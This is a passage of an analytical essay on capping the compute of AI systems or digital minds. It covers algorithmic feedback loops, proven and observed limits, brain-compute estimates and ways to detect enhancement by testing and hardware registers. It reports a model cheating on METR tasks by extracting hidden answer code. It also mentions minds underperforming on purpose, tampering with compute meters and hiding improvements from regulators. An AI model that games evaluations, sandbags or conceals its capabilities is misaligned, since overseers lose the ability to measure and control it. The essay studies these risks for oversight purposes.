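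Some forecasts of explosive growth also rely on a feedback loop that a hardware cap would break. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research, along with 5 per cent of the work in other fields, leads to explosive growth within six years, partly because a richer economy pays for more research. A capped mind could earn more by becoming more able, but it couldn't spend the money on a larger machine.

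A company could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour, and cheapest to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### One mind on its own quota

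A single mind has to take both its thinking and its experiments out of the same quota. Suppose it spends 20 per cent of its quota for 30 days looking for a more efficient way to run, and finds one that lets it do 1.2 times as much with the same operations. The search cost:

0.2 × 30 days = 6 days of quota

The improvement is worth an extra 0.2 days of quota every day, so it pays for itself in:

6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 days

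After that, the mind is better off for as long as it keeps running. Even a mind that is poor at research might benefit. If only one search in five succeeded, each success would use 30 days of quota, which would take 150 days to recover. If a single search produced a gain of only 2 per cent, recovering the quota it used would take 300 days.

The mind can then search again with its improved software. If each 1.2-fold gain takes 10 per cent more work than the last, each will still take less time than the one before, because the mind is working 20 per cent faster. Ten such gains would take about seven months and multiply efficiency by 6.2. If each gain takes 50 per cent more work than the last, the same ten would take about two years and nine months, and each would take longer than the one before.

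This assumes that experiments get cheaper along with thinking. Suppose half of the first project's time went on experiments that don't get cheaper. After a 1.2-fold gain in thinking speed, the same project would take:

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.92 of the time

That is a speed-up of only 1.09. Even the first loop now slows down, because each gain takes 10 per cent more work and the mind does research only 9 per cent faster. However fast the mind thinks, the project can never take less than half the original time, because the production function limits the speed-up to 2 when ρ = −1.

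A discovery also takes much longer to make up for the computing it uses if applying it means training a new mind. A successor that took 32 years of the whole quota to train and ran 1.2 times as efficiently would need another 160 years to make up for the computing used in training. Eth and Davidson think that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If efficiency rose 30-fold, a company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model better. That works when training takes two months to begin with, but a mind facing a 32-year training run would have to look for improvements it could install in itself, such as faster code, better notes or a small amount of further training.

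Adopting an improvement that somebody else found takes almost no compute by comparison, provided it needs no retraining. If reading about the method, installing it and checking that it works took half a day of the mind's quota, a 1.2-fold gain would make up for that in two and a half days. Even leading developers borrow most of their methods. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, though it still had to train a new model to use many of the other 12.

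Because copying a discovery takes so little compute, the loop is likely to be much stronger in a group than in a single mind. If one of 1,000 similar minds spends six days of quota on a discovery and publishes it, that works out to about nine minutes of quota per mind. If all 1,000 gave a fifth of their quotas of 10^15 FLOP/s to research and could divide the work evenly, in about six days they could perform as many operations as the Chinchilla experiments used. One mind giving the same share would need almost 17 years. Each mind would also be tempted to leave the research to the others, since a mind that waits gets the same improvement and keeps its whole quota.

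## What hardware can bound, and what a falling cap would require

Sharing discoveries can make a thousand capped minds more efficient, but it can't increase the number of operations their machines can perform. No future program can break that limit, because it follows from arithmetic. Other limits are only patterns researchers have observed in existing programs, and a better program might soon break them. Anyone who relies on a hardware cap needs to know which kind of limit they are relying on.

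### Limits that hold for any program

A mind with a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s can perform about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year, whatever software it runs. A chip with 640 billion bits of memory can hold at most 640 billion bits of information, because n bits can be in only 2^n different states. Compression can't raise this limit, since it saves space only when the data contain a pattern.

Both are limits on the machine. To get a limit on ability, someone has to prove that a task needs a certain number of steps. The textbook example is sorting a list by comparing items two at a time. A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The program therefore needs:

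2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log2(n!)

Five items can be arranged in 120 orders (5!). Six comparisons have only 64 possible outcomes, so guaranteeing a correct sort takes at least seven. For a million items, the minimum is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no comparison-based method can reduce that maximum by more than 3 per cent.

Even this limit depends on the method. A teacher can sort exam papers without comparing any two of them by putting each one on the pile for its mark. The limit also depends on what counts as a step. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) recounts an old result about Turing machines, which are simplified theoretical computers. A program can run in a half or a hundredth of the steps if the machine uses a larger alphabet, because each step then handles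 more information. Switching number formats on a chip can have a similar effect.

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proved a limit more closely related to thinking. He measured the complexity of a sequence of 0s and 1s by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that can learn to predict every sequence up to complexity n must be at least about n bits long, even if it has unlimited time and data.

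The proof pairs any given predictor with a second program that runs it, reads its guess for the next digit and outputs the opposite. The predictor is then wrong about every digit. The second program is barely longer than the predictor, because it only adds an instruction to flip the guess. So every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, and only a complex predictor can succeed on all sequences up to a high complexity.

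Legg points out that the same argument works for computing time, since flipping an answer takes almost no time. A mind with a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore can't learn to predict everything that a slightly faster machine with a copy of its software might do, however good that software is.

This limit is weak in practice, though. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, such as a long random string that repeats forever. Legg proved that the sequences that demand a long predictor are practically impossible to compute, so a mind would be unlikely to meet one. For all the others, one short program is enough. It runs every program up to a certain length and predicts with one that fits the digits so far. To predict the 51st digit, however, it would run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, or 5 × 10^30 steps. At 10^15 steps per second, that takes 160 million years. The theorem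 limits how short a very general predictor can be, but it doesn't establish how much a predictor can do in a reasonable time, which is what matters for a mind on a quota.

### Memory limits knowledge more than reasoning

Researchers have measured fairly precisely how much a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies that gave each person a random birthday, university, employer and so on. A model can't infer random facts, so its accuracy shows how much it has stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

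Rounding the finished models to 8 bits per weight lost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. For a chip with 80 GB of memory, this gives:

| Bits per weight | Weights that fit | Facts stored per weight | Facts stored in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 billion | 2 bits | 80 billion bits |
| 8 | 80 billion | 2 bits | 160 billion bits |
| 4 | 160 billion | 0.7 bits | 112 billion bits |

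Going from 8 bits per weight to 4 therefore lets the chip hold more weights but fewer facts, though a model trained at 4 bits from the start might do better. Even at 8 bits, the facts take up only a quarter of the chip's 640 billion bits, and nobody has proved that better software couldn't store more.

Software already makes a large difference to how close a model gets to 2 bits per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with each part of useful text, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less than without the useless text. Putting a label at the start of every useful passage, much like a website's name, cut the loss to a factor of 2, a tenfold gain in stored facts on the same hardware.

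In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83. Capacity also depends on what the model memorises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which models memorised random labels instead of strings, and their capacity was only about 0.8 bits per parameter. These are observations of particular models and training methods.

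Storage also doesn't determine how able a mind is. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their storage was full. With still more text, they memorised less of it and began to learn patterns that also held for text they had never seen.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It tested models on 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a bridge opened or the specialism of a little-known computer scientist. Among models of the same size, newer ones did no better than older ones. Their scores rose by 0.09 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by 2 points a month. That figure is less reliable because it is based on only 30 models and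 on scores reported by their developers. But the contrast is large, and scores at a fixed size also stayed flat on another test of pure recall.

A cap on memory would therefore limit what a mind knows by heart, and better software has not raised that limit so far. But a mind that can consult a library has less need to know things by heart, and a memory cap would do much less to limit reasoning. A cap on operations per second wouldn't limit knowledge well, since Li found that knowledge in sparse models depended more on the total number of weights than on the number used for each word.

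### Why nobody knows the minimum for most tasks

Proving that a task needs a certain amount of computation requires an exact statement of the task. Nobody has such a statement for giving good advice or running a business, so nobody can prove how much computation those tasks need.

Defining a task exactly may not be enough to show how little computation it needs. Language models spend most of their operations multiplying tables of numbers called matrices, and the definition of matrix multiplication fits on one line. The standard method takes about 2n^3 operations for two tables with n rows and n columns. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that a method discovered in the 1960s takes a number of operations proportional to n^2.81, and that nobody knew whether a method proportional to n^2 × log n exists. If n is 10,000, the standard method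 takes 2 × 10^12 operations, while reading the two tables takes 2 × 10^8 steps. The minimum could be anywhere in a wide part of that 10,000-fold gap.

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, proved in 1967, shows that some tasks have no fastest program. For these tasks, every program has a much faster alternative, which has a faster alternative of its own, without end. For one such task, ignoring constant factors, a program that takes 2^100 steps has an alternative that takes about 100.

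The theorem is much less useful to a capped mind than it sounds. Monroe (2009) explains in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* that Blum constructed these tasks purely to prove it. Whether any natural task behaves similarly is an open question. Some mathematicians suspect that multiplication has a slight speedup of this kind. For one family of matrix methods, there is always a better formula than the best one found so far. But according to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), most experts think that no natural task has the dramatic speedup Blum described. Even for Blum's tasks, no program can list the successively faster programs that solve them. Those programs also get longer, so a machine with limited memory would eventually have no room for the next one.

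Hutter got around the theorem by considering only programs that can be proved correct. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for faster programs that provably do the same task. It spends another tenth working out how long each would take, and the rest running the fastest one found so far. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the best program of this kind. So a fixed machine can, in principle, find nearly the best software for any well-defined task by itself.

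Finding the proof can take far too long. By Hutter's formula, a proof only 1,000 bits long, about two lines of text, could take more than 10^300 steps to find. Hutter also says the method does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which include most of what people would want a mind to do.

### What the brain shows

The human brain is a working example of human-level ability, so no proof is needed that such ability is possible. If a computer could reproduce what the brain does with a certain amount of computation, the minimum for human-level ability can't be higher than that. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and compared several ways of estimating the amount. One is to add up the computation needed to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to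 do the same tasks. Another is to start with a part that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up. Carlsmith also used the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to estimate an upper limit on how much computation the brain could be doing.

He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. Thirty years at the middle figure comes to:

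10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, which covers everything a thirty-year-old has seen, thought and learnt. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the total is between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft would ban training runs of 10^24 FLOP, though the match with the brain estimate is a coincidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly four such lifetimes.

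If the middle figure is right, a quota of about one H100 allows enough operations for a mind as able as a person, so a cap of this size may not keep AI well below human ability. There are several objections to this argument, however.

The estimate could be badly wrong, because neuroscientists know little about how brains process information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But Carlsmith noted that nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one in a wide range of situations. He was estimating the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks, and emulating a particular person might need much more detail.

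A direct copy of a brain would need memory as well as operations. If the brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes one byte to store, the copy would fill 100 terabytes, or the memory of 1,250 H100s. A cap of one chip might therefore rule out such a copy even if the chip were fast enough.

The thirty-year figure also leaves out much of the work, which evolution did in advance. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues, however, that the human genome is too small to contain a trained brain. It has about 3 billion letters, under a gigabyte at two bits per letter, while the weights of leading models take up terabytes. On this view, evolution provided the learning rules and the goals of learning, and each person still has to do the equivalent of training. This is a good answer to the claim that people are born already trained, but finding a short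 set of rules can take far more computation than using it, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search. An emulated brain would inherit the result of that search, while the designers of an AI system would have to find something as good themselves.

They may have a long way to go. The same essay estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or pieces of words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Making the models larger would not close the gap, because by the Chinchilla study's formula even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. The brain is evidence that a much better way of learning exists, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding it.

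We also can't infer from the brain how able a mind on 10^15 FLOP/s could become. Carlsmith says none of his methods directly gives the minimum compute needed to match human abilities, since the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's. Human-level ability might need far fewer operations than the brain uses, and a mind that used as many as the brain might be far more able than any person.

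### A ceiling that falls every year

If software keeps improving and nobody can prove where it must stop, one response is to keep lowering the cap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed this in a 2023 article for *Time*. He wanted a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI, to be lowered as algorithms improved.

The calculation is simple. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, the ceiling after t years has to be:

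starting ceiling ÷ g^t

Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the disputed rates of progress give very different schedules:

| Yearly gain | Ceiling after 5 years | Ceiling after 10 years | Time for one H100 to reach the 10-year ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.7 years |
| 1.57 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^22 | 4 months |
| 3 | 4 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^19 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 1 × 10^19 | 1 × 10^14 | a tenth of a second |

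Suppose regulators choose the wrong row and lower the ceiling by a factor of 1.57 a year while methods improve by a factor of 3. After five years, the largest legal training run has about 25 times as much effective compute as the largest one allowed when the law began. If they instead lower the ceiling by a factor of 3 a year while methods improve by 1.57, after five years it is about 25 times lower than it needs to be and bans systems no more capable than ones that were legal at the start.

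The right rate would probably also change once the cap took effect, since developers could no longer copy leaders with larger machines but would have more reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. If progress came in jumps, a cap that fell at the correct average rate could still be too high or too low for years at a time. Regulators could retrain a reference model each year with the best public methods and set the cap by its score, but this would miss any method that a developer kept secret.

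A falling ceiling also gets harder to enforce. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the ceiling would drop below 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins under the MIRI draft, in a little over four years. After five years, the 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep without monitoring could perform a forbidden training run in three days, compared with two years at the start. To keep the two-year delay, the limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall to about a fifteenth of one H100, and inspectors would have to track ordinary computers.

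Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds after the treaty takes effect. Their restrictions on algorithm research would also slow algorithmic improvement, so the cap would not have to fall as quickly.

It is unclear how far the ceiling would have to fall. To keep AI below human ability, the ceiling might have to go below 10^22 FLOP, the brain's total over thirty years at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Even this might not be low enough, because the brain's total isn't a minimum for human ability.

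### Lowering the quota of a running mind

Lowering a running mind's quota takes hardware away from someone who already exists, whereas lowering a ceiling on training restricts systems that nobody has built yet. To offset a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s would have to fall to about 4 × 10^12 in five years, below the lowest figure in Carlsmith's plausible range.

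The mind would stay as able as before only if it could install every improvement the schedule was based on. If it could install none, it would run 243 times slower, and an hour's thought would take ten days. Even if the schedule were based on a yearly gain of only 1.57, an hour's thought would take nine and a half hours. A mind might be able to use most of the measured gains only by building a successor, and an emulated person would have no measured gains to rely on.

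Cutting memory on the same schedule would be worse. After five years, an H100's 640 billion bits of memory would shrink to 2.6 billion. A mind with 40 billion weights wouldn't fit in that even at one bit per weight. Since better software hasn't helped models of a given size store more facts, the mind would have to forget most of what it knew. A falling quota should therefore apply to operations per second, not to memory.

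Regulators could let existing minds keep their old quotas and apply the lower ones only to new minds. Then a mind created in the first year would have 243 times the computing rate of one created five years later. If the older mind also installed the new methods, it would be far more able than the newer one, so the quotas would cause the kind of inequality they were meant to limit among digital persons. Regulators could instead lower each mind's quota according to the improvements it had installed, but they would have to know about those improvements, and every mind would have a reason to hide them.

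## Detecting enhancement by testing ability

A regulator who wants to match each mind's quota to its improvements must find out which minds have improved, and the most direct way is to test them. As a baseline, an examiner records a mind's score on a large set of tasks, along with the number of operations, the time and the tools it used. Later, the mind attempts new tasks of the same difficulty under the same limits. If its score has risen by more than chance would explain, it may have found a way to do more with the same hardware. The examiner doesn't need to read the mind's weights or understand its program, so the method would work on an emulated brain as well as on an AI system.

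An examiner who has kept a copy of the mind from the day of the baseline could also compare the old and new versions directly by giving both the same fresh tasks. AI developers can do this by keeping the old weights. For a digital person, it would mean storing a copy of them and running it for the test, which the person might reasonably refuse.

### Counting the operations

In a hypothetical example, an examiner limits how many operations a mind can spend on each task. The times are for a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s.

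| Operations per task | Time per task | Baseline score | Score a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 100 seconds | 40% | 50% |
| 10^18 | 17 minutes | 50% | 60% |
| 10^19 | 2.8 hours | 60% | 70% |

The mind now scores 60 per cent with 10^18 operations, where it used to need 10^19, so it has become ten times more efficient at these tasks. But an unchanged mind could also go from 50 to 60 per cent by taking ten times as long over each task. An examiner who recorded only scores would see the same rise in both cases.

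A model's reasoning-effort setting is a poor substitute for a count of the computation it uses. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the foundation's standard software, the model scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. Yet the low-effort run cost $38,166 and the maximum-effort run only $26,098, perhaps because a model that plans less makes more moves.

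Metering compute properly takes some work. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety, and the competition host AIcrowd set up a contest in which entrants write programs to estimate the average outputs of a neural network. In the second round, each program may use about 2.2 × 10^12 operations per network. According to AIcrowd's *Manage Your FLOP Budget*, software called flopscope counts the operations, and the count is the same on a laptop as on a large cluster.

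The organisers still had to tighten the rules. In the first round, entrants could do calculations outside flopscope, and each second of these used up part of their budget. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* bans such calculations, but entrants may still bring precomputed tables of numbers. A mind could likewise do much of its thinking before the exam and bring notes, and the count would omit that earlier thinking. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* also warns that entrants could tamper with the counter, so an examiner's meter would have to run somewhere the mind can't reach.

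When the compute budget is fixed, a better score points to a better method or to work done in advance. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the entrant skye_nygaard (2026) reported an error score 4.2 times lower than that of a random-sampling reference, though the scoring also rewards leaving part of the budget unused.

Some improvements don't raise the test score. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) found that one way of rounding a language model's weights to 4 bits left the quality of its answers the same, to within a small margin. A mind that did this to itself would score about the same while using much less memory. Faster code wouldn't change the score or the operation count. Under a cap on chips, an examiner therefore has to record time and memory as well as the score and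 operation count.

### How many tasks a test needs

A mind can do better at the second test by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to rule this out. For two separate sets of tasks with right or wrong answers, it becomes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of tasks in each test, and p₁ and p₂ are the mind's true success rates before and after. The value of z₁ depends on how often the examiner is willing to flag a mind that hasn't changed. It is 1.96 for 5 per cent of the time. The value of z₂ depends on how often the test should catch a real rise of this size, which statisticians call its power. It is 0.84 for 80 per cent of the time. For a rise from 50 to 60 per cent:

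n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 385

For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Halving the rise to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed. At 10^18 operations per task, a mind with a quota of 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 18 days to complete 1,560 tasks, and it would have to take the test twice. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate includes apparent falls as well as rises, so an examiner who ignored falls could detect the ten-point rise with about 300 tasks.

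Giving the old and new versions the same tasks further reduces the number of tasks needed, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Collecting several answers to each task also reduces it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a model's inconsistency from one answer to the next usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where tasks range evenly from very easy to very hard and the two versions' results are moderately correlated, detecting a ten-point rise takes 349 shared tasks with one answer each, or 114 with ten answers each. Collecting ten answers per task takes more computation in total but uses up fewer secret tasks.

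Related tasks have the opposite effect, since ten questions about one passage of text give the examiner less information than ten questions about different passages. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the margin of error on one popular reading test. The examiner would need nine times as many questions to compensate.

Small gains can go undetected at every retest and still add up. If a mind improves by three points a year, comparing its score on 385 tasks with the previous year's has only about a 13 per cent chance of detecting the gain. After four years, the mind has improved by 12 points, and a comparison with its original baseline would detect this 92 per cent of the time. The examiner should therefore keep the original baseline instead of replacing it each year.

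The formula assumes that the test stays the same, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that one Claude model solved 6 percentage points more of the same coding tasks with no limits on memory and processors than with the strictest limits. Some of the extra successes came from bulky approaches that would have run out of memory under tight limits. Moderate differences in the limits changed the score by less than 2 points. An examiner would therefore have to loosen the limits a great deal between the baseline and the retest to produce a large part of a ten-point rise by accident.

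A model's score can differ a good deal between runs, even with the same setup. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

An examiner can measure this kind of error before accusing anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) first compares two samples of answers from an unchanged model, which ought to show no difference, and then tests models altered by known amounts. Kaplan was testing for changes in behavior, such as willingness to help with harmful requests, but the same checks would work for ability. The known change could be an increase in the number of operations allowed. If an unchanged mind scores four points higher with twice as many operations, doubling its efficiency should raise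 its score by about the same amount.

### False alarms among a million minds

Suppose regulators test a million minds, of which 1 per cent are enhanced. The test catches 80 per cent of the enhanced minds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

10,000 enhanced minds × 80% = 8,000 correct alarms

990,000 other minds × 5% = 49,500 false alarms

Only about one flagged mind in seven is enhanced, and the test misses another 2,000 enhanced minds. Cutting the quota of every flagged mind would mostly punish minds that aren't enhanced.

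Regulators could retest the flagged minds, or use a longer test and demand stronger evidence from the start. The task counts in the table are for detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

| Method | Tasks in each test | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 385 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| The same, then a second test for flagged minds | 385, then 385 more | 6,400 | 2,475 | 72% |
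| One test at the 0.1% level | 837 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |

The strict test does best, but every mind has to take a test more than twice as long. The second test adds less testing because only 57,500 minds have to take it, but it needs its own baseline. Otherwise, a mind that was merely unlucky on its first baseline would seem to have improved every time it was tested.

These remedies correct only for luck. If much looser memory limits raised everyone's score by a few points, a longer test would detect that rise more reliably and could flag even more innocent minds.

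### One model with several scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two kinds of scaffolding. The standard kind is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with it. The other kind uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions. With those features, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day, and the run cost about $7,000 less. It scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none.

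News outlets widely compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard scaffolding. The Next Web made the same mistake in its launch coverage, then pointed it out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that two scaffolding features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model, while it wrote only a sixth as much text.

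A capped mind can become more efficient by improving its scaffolding, such as its way of keeping notes. A test in which the examiner always supplies the scaffolding will miss this improvement. But if the examiner supplies it for the baseline and the mind uses its own in the retest, an unchanged mind could appear much more able. The examiner should test the mind both ways each time and keep the results separate, as ARC Prize now does. If the score rises only when the mind uses its own scaffolding, the scaffolding is probably the cause.

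Scoring rules can make as much difference. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with this scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such cases:

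| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. An examiner who counted cheating as failure at the baseline and as success at the retest would measure a 24-fold improvement in an unchanged model.

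The ranges around METR's estimates can be wide for other models too. Its estimate for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so even double the estimate would fall within the range. Comparing two versions on the same tasks should be more precise than comparing separate estimates, for the reason Miller gives. But METR's hardest tasks take people many hours, and an examiner would struggle to collect hundreds of them.

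### Practice, narrow gains and ordinary learning

A mind can raise its score by practising on the test. ARC Prize therefore publishes some tasks, hides others, and compares a model's scores on the two sets. On the previous version of its test, where the two sets were about equally hard, it accepts a new high score from outside researchers only if the scores differ by at most 3 percentage points.

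Hidden tasks don't stay hidden forever. ARC Prize has to send some of them to AI companies' servers. It releases a new version of the test roughly every year, partly because of the risk of leaks. A million minds taking the same exam would presumably leak it much faster. According to AIcrowd, the estimation contest avoids this by generating new random networks for the final ranking. Generating new problems works when a computer can create and mark them, but would be much harder for tests of judgement or good advice.

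A real improvement can also be narrow, like that of the runner who learned to remember digits but not letters. If a mind improves by ten points on one of 20 abilities, its average rises by only half a point. Kaplan ran into a similar problem, because an overall score would not have shown changes concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

Testing each ability separately produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, an unchanged mind has a 64 per cent chance of being flagged by at least one. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing test results that can correct for this. It applied such a correction to a public ranking of models, and a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant. The correction raises the number of tasks needed for each ability from 385 to about 730, or 14,600 in all. At 10^18 operations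 per task, these would use the mind's whole quota for more than five months.

Ordinary learning is harder to exclude, because it is a real gain in ability. A mind that has worked as an accountant for a year should have improved at accounting. The examiner could compare it with minds in similar jobs with unaltered software, if there are any. If those minds improve by six points in a year and the suspected mind improves by ten, only four points are suspicious, and detecting a four-point rise takes about six times as many tasks as detecting a ten-point rise.

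Another approach is to choose tasks where experience helps little. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, and members of the public with no special skill at puzzles could solve them. But a mind that already scores 99.9 per cent has almost no room to show improvement, so a useful baseline needs tasks that the mind usually fails.

### What a score can establish

If a mind solves many hard, unseen tasks within its limits and without cheating, it has at least that much ability. A low score doesn't set an upper limit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's test of its own model a lower bound, because somebody else with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that there is always some way to raise a model's performance further,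 so testers have no clear point to stop. A mind may also underperform on purpose.

A test score is only a lower bound on a mind's ability, so the difference between two scores doesn't bound how much that ability has changed. If a mind scores 50 per cent at the baseline and 60 per cent a year later, it may have been capable of 60 all along but kept worse notes during the first test. If it scores 50 per cent both times, it may still have improved a great deal in ways the test failed to bring out. Testing with more than one kind of scaffolding and several limits on operations reduces both risks but can't remove them.

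Even when the rise is real, the score doesn't show what caused it. The mind may have found a better algorithm, copied another mind's notes or learned from a year of work. Fresh tasks can rule out memorised answers, and a reliable meter can rule out longer thinking during the exam. But a test of ability can't be used to distinguish a mind that has rewritten its own program from one that has studied hard if both now solve the same tasks with the same number of operations.

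## Detecting enhancement by checking software and research

To find out why a mind's scores have risen, a regulator would have to look at its hardware, its software and the research behind that software. Most work on such checks concerns treaties between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors have to confirm both that the computing a developer declares happened and followed the rules, and that there was no undeclared computing on known or hidden machines.

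Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle be enough on its own, so using several would provide backup. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent.

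The report covers thousands of high-end chips running for months. It leaves out smaller uses because checking them would take more precise methods and might mean inspecting ordinary people's computers. A digital mind on a single chip is far below that scale, so methods that work for a treaty may not work for a quota on persons.

### Counting chips and power

The simplest check is a register of hardware. Under the MIRI draft, countries would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would count broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction. New chips are fairly easy to track because, as Scher and colleagues point out, one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and another,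 ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

A register would reveal that a mind had moved to a larger machine. If the mind rents its hardware, the cloud company's records could reveal this too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of allocation logs, bills and usage figures to add up each customer's operations. The cloud companies would have to share these records, since each sees only the computing it sells.

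Electricity use can help inspectors find unregistered machines, but only large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. An H100 needs roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, so a mind on one chip would use about as much power as a toaster, and 0.1 megawatts would power about 100 chips. Large hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use power around the clock, and inspectors can't distinguish a data centre of this size by its electricity supply.

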